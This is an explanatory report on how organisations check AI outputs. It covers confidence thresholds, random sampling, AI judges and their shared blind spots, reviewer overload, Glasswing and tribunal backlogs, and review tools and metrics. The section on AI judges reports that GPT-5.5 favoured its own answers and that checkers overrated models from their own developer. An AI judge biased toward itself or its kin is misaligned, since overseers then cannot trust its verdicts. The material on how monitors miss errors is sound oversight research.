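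Newer models still differ widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models who wrote various stories, papers and reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a different guessing task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence had only a weak positive correlation with correctness for Claude Fable 5, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. Both tasks are unusual, and the results may not carry over to letters or summaries. But they are a good reason for an organisation to test a model's confidence on its own outputs before relying on it.

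Confident mistakes remain the main problem. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Routing rules based on the models' outputs sent reviewers only 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, while random selection would have sent about 20%. Scorers that used the models' internal states found 26% to 40%, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those states.

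### One threshold, very different queues

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much a routing rule can depend on technical details that few managers would think to ask about. Yorke had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations. These varied details such as whether the instructions included examples or told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy against human labels barely changed, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%.

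Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any output with a score below 0.99 to a person for review. The score was the highest probability the model assigned to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. For every 10,000 outputs, people would therefore have to review between 90 and 4,100. A public body could truthfully say in either case that a person reviews the uncertain outputs.

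In the default configuration, the rule helped somewhat. It flagged 36% of outputs, and the model was right on 83.6% of the rest, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step first, almost every score was close to 1, so the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs. Accuracy on the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall.

The scores may partly explain this result. When reasoning came before the answer, the point chosen for the score could fall before the final label, so the score may not have measured confidence in that label. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also studied just one task and one model, with no actual reviewers, and some of the human labels are debatable. People had filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under crime, while three of the configurations filed it under social welfare.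 The exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake with its scores, and would discover it only by counting what the rule flags and checking some of what it releases.

If people had reviewed only the outputs on which the eight configurations disagreed, they would have missed 191 questions, about 16% of the total, where all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human one. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that organisations are expected to carry out testing and oversight but aren't consistently asked to report how their rules select outputs for review.

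### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling can reveal faults that the other methods never send to anyone, but it mainly provides an estimate of the fault rate. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a reviewer finds no faults in the sample, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, that value is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If an insurer checks 300 randomly chosen letters and all are sound, it can be 95% confident that at most 1% of its letters are faulty.

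Finding no faults in a small sample is weak evidence that faults are rare. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms raised by AI checkers and found that none was clearly a false alarm. By the rule of three, the true share of clear false alarms among such cases could still be as high as 3/25, or 12%. Showing that a fault rate is no higher than 0.1% would require checking 3,000 letters and finding no faults, which would cost $12,000 at $4 per letter.

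The calculation holds only if reviewers catch every fault in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × n), and 300 apparently clean letters show only that the fault rate is below about 1.4%. Dong and colleagues measured a catch rate of 44% when people with teaching experience looked for planted errors in AI assessments, and at that rate the bound is 2.3%. Those reviewers also objected to 10% of the sound scores, so they would almost never have judged a sample of 300 to be clean.

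If reviewers do reject some of the sample, the insurer has to correct for the faulty letters they miss and the good ones they reject. The standard method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share rejected, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If reviewers with a 70% catch rate and a 4% false-alarm rate reject 5.3% of letters, the estimated fault rate is (5.3 − 4)/(70 − 4), or about 2%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. Because the result is so sensitive to reviewers' mistakes, an insurer that hasn't measured them can't reliably estimate its system's fault rate.

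A random sample of all letters can also miss errors concentrated in one category. Suppose 0.5% of the letters concern flood claims, and the system gets every one wrong. A random sample of 300 letters would contain no flood letters about one time in five. The insurer should therefore sample each important category separately, and include letters that a confidence gate would send without review.

Sampling can be worthwhile even if the checks cost more than the harm they avoid. At $200 of harm per fault, checking 300 letters costs $1,200 and avoids about $840 of harm. The insurer pays the remaining $360 for an estimate of its fault rate, which it needs for every other calculation here.

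### Letting software look first

A first-pass checker is software, often a second AI model, that screens outputs before a person sees them, so people don't spend time on outputs that software can rule out. At VG, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. Trattner reports that in October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts before a journalist saw them. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

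The rejection rate doesn't show how good the second model is. It would reject about 100 of 600 attempts. If 90 of those were bad, it would save the journalists a good deal of reading, but if only 30 were, it would mostly discard sound work, although headlines are easy to replace. To find out how many rejections were right and how many bad suggestions got through, VG could have people review a random sample of both the rejected and the accepted suggestions.

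A first-pass checker also reduces the value of the human check. If software removes 70% of the insurer's faulty letters, the fault rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%. At $2,000 of harm per fault, a human check then avoids an average of $8.40 of harm per letter instead of $28, which still justifies spending $4. At $200 of harm per fault, it avoids 84 cents, which doesn't.

### How well AI judges agree with experts

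An AI judge is an AI model that grades other models' outputs. The best ones now match experts on some tasks. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about the same as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). Judging is even easier when there is a known answer to compare against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether reported security flaws matched documented ones, and it agreed with two human annotators in 48 of 50 cases.

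AI judges did worse on questions that doctors had asked at work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare answers from four AI systems, then gave three of those systems the same comparisons. The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others differently. On a scale from 1 (the same order as the doctors) to −1 (the reverse order), Gemini 3.1 Pro's rankings averaged 0.47 and Claude Opus 4.8's averaged 0.27. GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20. These averages are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes the score by a third of a point.

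High agreement between AI judges and people can also mislead when the people disagree among themselves. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three sets of software tasks, such as summarising code, and compared the AI judges with a person held out from each human panel. The best AI judges from the original studies agreed with the rest of the panel less than that person did.

AI judges are much better at distinguishing faulty outputs from correct ones when they can see the evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and inserted a single error into each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. When six AI judges saw only the agent's final answer, they were in much the same position as the claims handler with no file. They flagged 56% of the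 correct records and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When they saw the agent's full record, including the data it had retrieved, they flagged faulty records 75 percentage points more often than correct ones.

Rare faults are a problem for AI judges too. Ghafouri calculates that if only 1% of records were faulty, three quarters of the strongest judge's warnings would be false. People would have to sort through these warnings or learn to ignore them.

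A checker can also detect a problem without triggering any action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their company's AI system for taking food and drink orders. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic gate caught two of them. In a larger batch, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. But in a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge attached to the system had written 114 notes about problems with customers' baskets or order confirmations. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so connecting it to the judge's findings would have helped more than a better model.

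### Checkers with the same blind spots

Adding more AI judges may not make checking much more accurate. A few mediocre judges would together be very reliable if they made their mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

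The nine models tended to be wrong about the same items. Kohli measures the effect with a formula from survey statistics: k judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An organisation that releases outputs because several models approve them should not assume that unanimous approval makes an output almost certainly correct.

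Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same pattern in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared language models with cheap classifiers that return only a choice and a probability. When a classifier was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated more than 85% of its mistakes, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Sending the classifier's uncertain cases to a language model added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge. It did reduce costs, because the language models were at least 16 times as expensive to run. So there is a good case for putting a cheap checker first, mainly to save money.

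A checker can share more errors with the model that produced the output when the two models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a checker marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The study found that checkers overrated less accurate models, especially those from the checker's own developer.

People and AI checkers can also miss the same errors. Ghafouri cites research in which AI judges noticed additions and changes in clinical notes but did little better than chance on omissions, which human reviewers also struggle to find. Suppose software has removed the insurer's easy faults and left 0.6% of letters faulty, and reviewers catch only 30% of these harder faults instead of 70%. At $2,000 of harm per faulty letter, a human check avoids an average of $3.60 in harm, less than its $4 cost. The insurer would need to measure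 its reviewers' catch rate on letters that the software passes, because their catch rate on unscreened letters would be misleadingly high.

Adding a checker that works differently helps more than adding similar ones. Ghafouri combined the majority verdict of the six AI judges with a set of fixed rules that compared each record with the patient's file. The judges caught 87% of the inserted errors and the rules 71%, but together they caught 97%. Going from the best single judge to all six had barely helped. The judges caught all of the wrong medical codes, which the rules missed entirely, while the rules caught 70% of misreported test results and the judges 35%. The comparison favored the rules because Ghafouri used only original records that had already passed them, so the rules could not raise false alarms on those records.

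The insurer could add a rule of this kind quite cheaply. Software could look up the exclusion each refusal letter relies on, compare it with the recorded cause of the damage, and hold the letter if they don't match. That would stop the burst-pipe refusal, however convincing the letter was, provided someone had recorded the cause correctly.

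## When output outgrows the reviewers

An organisation can generate more AI output within minutes by paying for more computing, but reviewing the extra output takes more hours from people who know the work. If an insurer's system drafts 20,000 letters a month instead of 10,000, handlers who spend four minutes reviewing each one need about 1,330 hours instead of 670. The insurer would have to find and train four or five more people, and unread letters would pile up in the meantime.

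### How a queue builds

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten outputs an hour, or one every six minutes. In the simplest queue model, if eight arrive each hour, the average output takes 30 minutes to get through review, including 24 minutes of waiting. If 9.5 arrive each hour, it takes two hours. The average time in hours is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of outputs the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

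The model assumes that outputs arrive at random, review times vary at random, and one reviewer takes the outputs in order. The waiting comes from this variation. If an output arrived exactly every 7.5 minutes and each check took exactly six, no output would wait. With random arrivals but checks of exactly six minutes, the 30 minutes would fall to 18, and the two hours to just over one. But a system that delivers a whole night's work at 9 a.m. causes longer waits than the model predicts.

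Raising the flow from eight outputs an hour to 9.5 adds only 19% more output and makes each one take four times as long to get through review. A manager might see the lower rate as wasteful because it leaves the reviewer idle for about 12 minutes of every hour.

When ten or more outputs arrive an hour, the reviewer's backlog grows without limit. If 12 arrive each hour, it grows by about two an hour, so the reviewer ends a seven-hour day with about 14 unread outputs and starts the next day with them.

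### What organisations do with the surplus

Suppose the reviewer has 100 hours a month, enough to check 1,000 outputs. If 5% are faulty and the reviewer catches 70% of those, the reviewer misses 15 faulty outputs a month. Output then rises to 1,200 a month, of which 60 are faulty. The organisation has five main options.

| Response | Errors that escape in the month | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
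| Cut each check from six minutes to five | 24, if the catch rate falls to 60% | The reviewer keeps up |
| Approve the extra 200 in bulk, unread | 25 | The records still show 1,200 approvals |
| Check a random sample of 200 and release the rest | 53 | The organisation saves 80 hours and can estimate its fault rate |
| Hire someone for another 20 hours | 18 | The organisation pays more and has to wait for the recruit |
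| Let the extra 200 wait | 15 | The backlog grows by 200 a month |

Shorter checks do less damage than bulk approval as long as the catch rate stays above about 58%. An organisation would have to measure its catch rate, because shorter checks could lower it much further. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

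Bulk approval does less harm if the organisation has a good way to pick the safest outputs, but outsiders can't easily tell when reviewers are doing it. Naito points out that reviewers at an overloaded institution go on approving work and reporting the same throughput, although they may be judging submissions in batches, or by the applicant's reputation instead of the content.

Letting outputs wait keeps the review as thorough as before, though the reviewer will still miss about three of the ten faults in the waiting outputs. After a year, the backlog would be 2,400 outputs, and each new one would wait more than two months. Whether that is better than releasing a few more errors depends on how much harm the delay does.

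### Software flaws waiting for a fix

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software as part of Project Glasswing. Somebody has to check each finding, and then the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to write a fix.

By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

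The reports then join a second queue, where they wait for the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so only about 4% were marked fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 patched flaws, or about 12% of those reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

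The queue has grown quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures quoted in a post on the security website Openwall (2026). Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that ratio, a reviewer who can handle ten outputs an hour would receive 65. This overstates the gap a little, because maintainers can also close a report by rejecting it, and the newest reports would have no patch yet even without a queue.

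Some findings lost their value while they waited. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that fixes rose by only 15 between early September and early November, while duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. According to VulnCheck, the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in a dramatic story. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with the same models and fix in their own products.

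Anthropic has shortened the first queue partly by leaving the checking to maintainers. It sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the independent check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The 94.2% figure can be accurate without helping Stenberg, because it covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed.

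### Claims waiting for a judge

Britain's employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers, receive AI output from people who use chatbots to write their claims. In the year to March 2026, according to Workplace Journal (2026), the tribunals received 50,000 single claims (those brought by one person) and closed 26,000. That left 64,000 open, 55% more than a year earlier. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows the gap between new and closed claims still widening in April to June, when new single claims were up 28% on the same quarter of 2025 and the number closed was down 6%.

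Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* puts the average time from claim to closure at 59.6 weeks in April, nearly three months longer than a year before. New claimants could wait much longer, because the cases in that average joined a shorter queue. If the tribunals took claims in order and kept closing 26,000 a year, a new claim at the end of a queue of 64,000 would take about two and a half years to close.

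The tribunals' presidents think AI is partly responsible. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* quotes them as saying AI is "likely behind an increase in the complexity of claims". They also connect AI to a surge in applications for interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed worker's wages coming until the case is decided. There used to be about 20 a year, and most tribunal offices now receive about that many each month. An employment lawyer told the same outlet that AI-generated claims can run to hundreds of pages.

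The evidence for AI's role is still weak. The judges themselves call it anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) treats AI's part in rising caseloads across administrative justice as an open question. Another lawyer quoted by Scottish Legal News blames years of underfunding that began well before generative AI.

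The figures partly support that lawyer. If claims rose by 39% to reach 50,000, the tribunals received about 36,000 the year before. That is 10,000 more than they now close in a year, so the backlog would have grown even if claims had not risen, though AI may have made it grow faster.

### The argument for limiting what enters review

Naito argues that adding reviewers cannot solve this kind of problem for long. Reviewers can do their job properly only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L stays above C, review becomes nominal, meaning that people still approve submissions but no longer examine them carefully.

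The argument covers institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit, mistakes can do serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct, and people remain accountable for the result. Naito assumes that the review load grows by a constant percentage each year and review capacity by a constant amount. The load then overtakes capacity after t years, when (1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at). Here g is the annual growth rate of the load, s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of initial capacity.

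Suppose an institution starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 10% of that initial capacity each year, while its load grows by 30% a year. It would be overloaded in just under four years. If it doubled both its staff and its yearly hiring, it would last about 7.4 years. If it instead halved its load's growth rate to 15%, it would last almost ten years.

Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review, without judging content at that stage. An AI judge could make the same kinds of mistake as the system it checks, and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to save. The institution would verify who is submitting, allow each person a fixed number of submissions, and cap the hours reviewers spend. It would also score each submission by things a computer can count, such as pages, patent claims and references.

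Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend their own time on each extra submission, for example by waiting for hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito prefers time to money because wealthy applicants could easily pay a fee, but offers the office wait only to show that such a system is possible. Waiting at an office would be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

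Some institutions already limit submissions or charge for their length. The preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month in 2026, and the European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the fifteenth. When the patent office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. People could use AI to get around a page limit or a score in the same way, perhaps within a year or two.

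In Naito's simulations, the full scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if applicants learned to beat the score within about six years. Naito had to assume the ranges for these simulations, so the three-year figure is not a forecast. The limit on submissions was the more robust part, and it was enough on its own if submissions became more numerous but not harder to review.

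### How well the assumptions hold

Tribunal recruitment supports the assumption that capacity grows slowly. didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026) reports that the service in England and Wales tried to recruit 36 judges but recruited only 25.5.

Software companies are a counterexample. Anthropic said in an early update on Glasswing that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. By late November, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These companies control both finding and fixing flaws, and they can move staff and AI tools between the two, which a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings cannot do. A burst of patches also doesn't prove that a company can keep raising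 its capacity every year, as it would need to do to keep up with a load that grows by a constant percentage.

First-pass AI checkers could also raise review capacity. Naito objects that people must verify an AI checker before they can rely on it. This is true, but they can do it by testing a sample of its verdicts, and the sample doesn't have to double when output doubles. The harder problem is that checkers and people can miss the same errors.

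Steady percentage growth is also uncertain. Naito cites research in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. That is a one-time jump, and if output then levelled off, an institution could handle it with a single round of hiring reviewers.

Overload doesn't always turn review into a formality. It has clearly caused delays in the tribunals, but the caseload figures don't show whether judges now examine claims less carefully. A court can leave a claim in the queue for a year, whereas a claims handler with a target of 90 letters an hour has to rush and misses errors.

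The remedy suits some queues better than others. Anthropic already has a policy of pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle, and a journal can limit submissions without breaking any law. Naito accepts that courts have less freedom because people have a right to bring a case. Dino (2026) reports in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* that the tribunals' presidents have instead issued guidance reinforcing the high bar for interim relief. A judge still has to read each application to decide whether it meets that bar.

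A limit on AI output would help the insurer only with output it doesn't need, such as extra marketing emails. It would still have to send claims letters to customers. If it had only 500 hours a month for review, it could check 7,500 AI drafts of those letters. Writing the other 2,500 by hand at 15 minutes each would take another 625 hours, while checking AI drafts of them would take about 170.

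## The tools, records and rules that reviewers need

Suppose a claims handler has decided to pay for a customer's new kitchen floor after a burst pipe, but not for a sofa, and asks the insurer's AI system to draft the letter. The draft reads well, but it gives the customer 14 days to send the plumber's invoice when the policy allows 30. Whether the customer sees this mistake depends partly on the handler and partly on the insurer's oversight infrastructure, meaning the software, records, staff, training and rules that make human checks possible.

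### One letter from request to dispatch

When the handler asks for the letter, the system should store the request, the insurer's standing instructions, the version of the AI model and the draft. If the wrong deadline came from a change to the standing instructions last Tuesday, the insurer can use this record to list every letter drafted since then, so staff don't have to reread thousands of letters to find the faulty ones.

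The system also needs to attach the claim, the plumber's report and the customer's policy. Without these source documents, a reviewer can judge only whether the letter sounds right. Attaching the wrong version of the policy may be worse than attaching nothing. If the insurer cut the deadline to 14 days in this year's policies, but the customer's older policy still applies, a careful handler could check the letter against the new policy and approve the wrong deadline.

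The review screen shows the draft next to these documents. If handlers have to open three other programs to find a policy, they will probably look it up only for letters that seem odd. This letter looks normal, so they probably wouldn't check it.

When the handler sees the clause and changes the deadline from 14 to 30 days, an edit record keeps both versions. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did. If the insurer keeps only the corrected letter, nobody learns that handlers are fixing the same deadline 40 times a week, and the instructions stay wrong until a handler misses the error.

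The draft letter also includes a refusal to pay for the sofa because of "wear and tear", and the handler isn't sure that this clause applies. The handler needs an escalation route. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes one with set triggers, named parties and response times. For example, a handler who can't match a refusal to a clause might send it to a named senior colleague, who answers within one working day. Without such a route, the handler must guess or fall behind, and approving the letter is the quickest option.

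The approval record should show who approved the letter, when, and the exact text they approved. If a person or a program changes the text afterwards, the approval should lapse. Otherwise the insurer can't prove that anyone approved the letter the customer received.

Two weeks later, the customer objects that the sofa was nearly new. The insurer needs a way to reopen the case, send a corrected letter and search for other letters with the same mistake. Without one, it might correct this customer's letter and leave the mistake in 50 others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking that a different person re-examines the case. It also warns against judging a complaints process by the number of complaints, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences.

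If the search shows that the system has misread the wear-and-tear clause for weeks, somebody has to stop it from drafting letters and hold those that haven't gone out. AESIA wants every system to have a way to shut it off immediately and a plan for continuing its work. Without the system, handlers would need 2,500 hours a month to write all 10,000 letters at 15 minutes each, compared with about 670 to check AI drafts. A manager with no plan for covering those hours will hesitate to stop the system even when it is plainly wrong. A workable plan might have handlers write urgent letters themselves and tell other customers to expect a delay.

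### What a good review screen does

A good review screen links each claim in the output to the relevant source passage. In the flood letter, clicking "14 days" would show the reviewer the clause that allows 30 days. The screen should also mark any claim without a source, since invented facts turn up among those claims.

If a handler sends a draft back and the system rewrites it, the new version should mark every change, including any in paragraphs the handler had already accepted. Otherwise the handler has to reread everything or trust that the system changed only what it was asked to change.

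Rejecting should take no more effort than approving. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer figures when they also had to enter the correct one. The insurer could give both buttons the same size and number of clicks, and collect reasons later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This evens out the effort, but at 20 seconds per reason, it adds about 56 hours of work for 10,000 letters a month, and handlers may soon paste in the same sentence every time.

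Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested what a screen should show next to an AI's answer. Participants read answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding, and judged whether each was correct. About 30% were wrong. The researchers had created these by telling a model to produce plausible errors, then editing them to match the style of the correct answers. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had reduced their raids on a rare bird's nests from 53% to 22%, and the wrong answer was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

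One group of participants had the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model. People worked faster with either aid than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be best for complicated answers.

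The comparison put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The explanations might have done less harm if the model had been told to look for problems. The participants also saw far more errors than most reviewers do, and saw them in articles written for the general public.

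The search program looked for paragraphs resembling the answer, so a wrong answer could bring up whatever most resembled the mistake. An insurance letter that refuses a burst-pipe claim as "water damage" would probably bring up the water damage exclusion, while the clause that covers burst pipes might be ten pages away. If the letter omits something, the program has no words to use in searching for it.

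Some screens try to flag omissions directly. *CARE* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which three clinicians each reviewed 25 medical documents. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60% of the real omissions when software marked content that the AI summary might have wrongly left out, compared with 50% without the software. The improvement is encouraging, but with only three clinicians it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The software flagged about 25 items per review, and fewer than one in five was a real omission by the study's own reference labels. The clinicians' highlights were no more precise, so both software and clinicians seem to raise many false alarms when looking for omissions.

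Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a screen works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An insurer would learn more by comparing how often its handlers catch the same faulty letters on the old and new screens than by asking for their opinions.

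### Measuring the reviewers

Planted errors give the most direct measure of a catch rate, but organisations differ on where to plant them. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes only in a test environment, because a mistake such as a wrong insulin dose could cause real harm in live use. But airports plant their fake weapons during ordinary work. People who know they are being tested may look harder, so a catch rate from a test environment is probably too high. The insurer could plant errors in its live queue of letters if its software blocked those letters from being sent.

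A second review of a sample can find errors beyond those planted to test reviewers. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), for example, two staff members separately checked the same 507 findings that an AI agent had compiled about ten scholars. The study counted a finding as usable only if both accepted or edited it. It also recorded the reason for each rejection and the time spent on each scholar.

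Two independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one handler finds 20 faults in a batch of letters, another finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second handler caught 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The second handler's 15 faults would then be 60% of the total, so the batch contains about 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain unfound. The estimate assumes that the handlers miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook omissions, the true number is higher.

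Time per check is easy to record and mainly useful for identifying checks that were too quick to be real. Most people need more than a minute to read a 300-word letter, so a handler who approves one in eight seconds hasn't read it, unless they already knew the text. Long times are weaker evidence, since a letter may sit open on the screen while the handler is at lunch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available per decision and monitoring the queue length.

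The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, is the most ambiguous measure, but also the most tempting because software can count it automatically. In each of the cases below, a reviewer rejects 50 out of 1,000 letters.

| Case | Faulty letters | Faulty letters rejected | Sound letters rejected | Faulty letters that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, fairly good system | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
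| Inattentive reviewer, poor system | 200 | 46 | 4 | 154 |
| Reviewer who rejects at random to meet a target | 50 | 3 | 47 | 47 |

The override rate is 5% in every case, but the number of escaped errors ranges from five to 154. A manager who sees only the rate can't tell which reviewer did well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* makes the related point that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

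An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is right if the reviewer has seen enough outputs. When 2% of letters are faulty, a batch of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing no faults, so zero overrides in 50 letters is weak evidence of poor reviewing. For 500 letters, the chance is about one in 24,000. The insurer must also count edits, because a handler who corrects every deadline before pressing "approve" is reviewing well but has an override rate of zero.

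Errors that customers report later provide another check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each defect in AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed the output, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped with the review, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. The insurer could do the same with its letters. It could then see whether most of the wrong deadlines that customers report come from letters a handler approved, which would mean a problem with its reviews, or from letters nobody read, which would mean a problem with its routing.

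### Rules around the tools

The review process needs an owner who answers for its results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that this person and the reviewers be separate from the team that builds or runs the AI models, since that team has a reason to prefer few rejections. The insurer also needs to decide who may stop the system. If only the head of IT can do it, a fault that a handler notices on Friday evening may continue until Monday. The insurer could let any senior handler pause the letters but require the process owner's approval to restart them.

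The right to reject a letter does little good if using it hurts the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career where the employer measures throughput. The insurer could therefore leave rejected and escalated letters out of its handlers' hourly target.

Workload limits should be based on how long a proper check takes. At four minutes per letter, a handler could check 105 letters in a seven-hour shift without pauses, so a limit of 80 would leave time for breaks and escalations. If the insurer can't provide enough time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises letting the system act by itself within strict limits instead of keeping the task in an approval queue. This at least avoids presenting the handlers as a safeguard when they don't have time to check properly.

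Training has to explain what overseeing an AI system involves. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, most people asked to oversee a system that graded students' tests started grading all the tests themselves and comparing the marks. This is thorough, but it saves no time. Some participants took a better approach. They learned where the AI was weak and concentrated on the tests it was more likely to get wrong, such as ones with unusual answers, full marks or no marks. Courses should therefore include real examples of the system's mistakes. AESIA adds that a training programme should test whether people have understood it.

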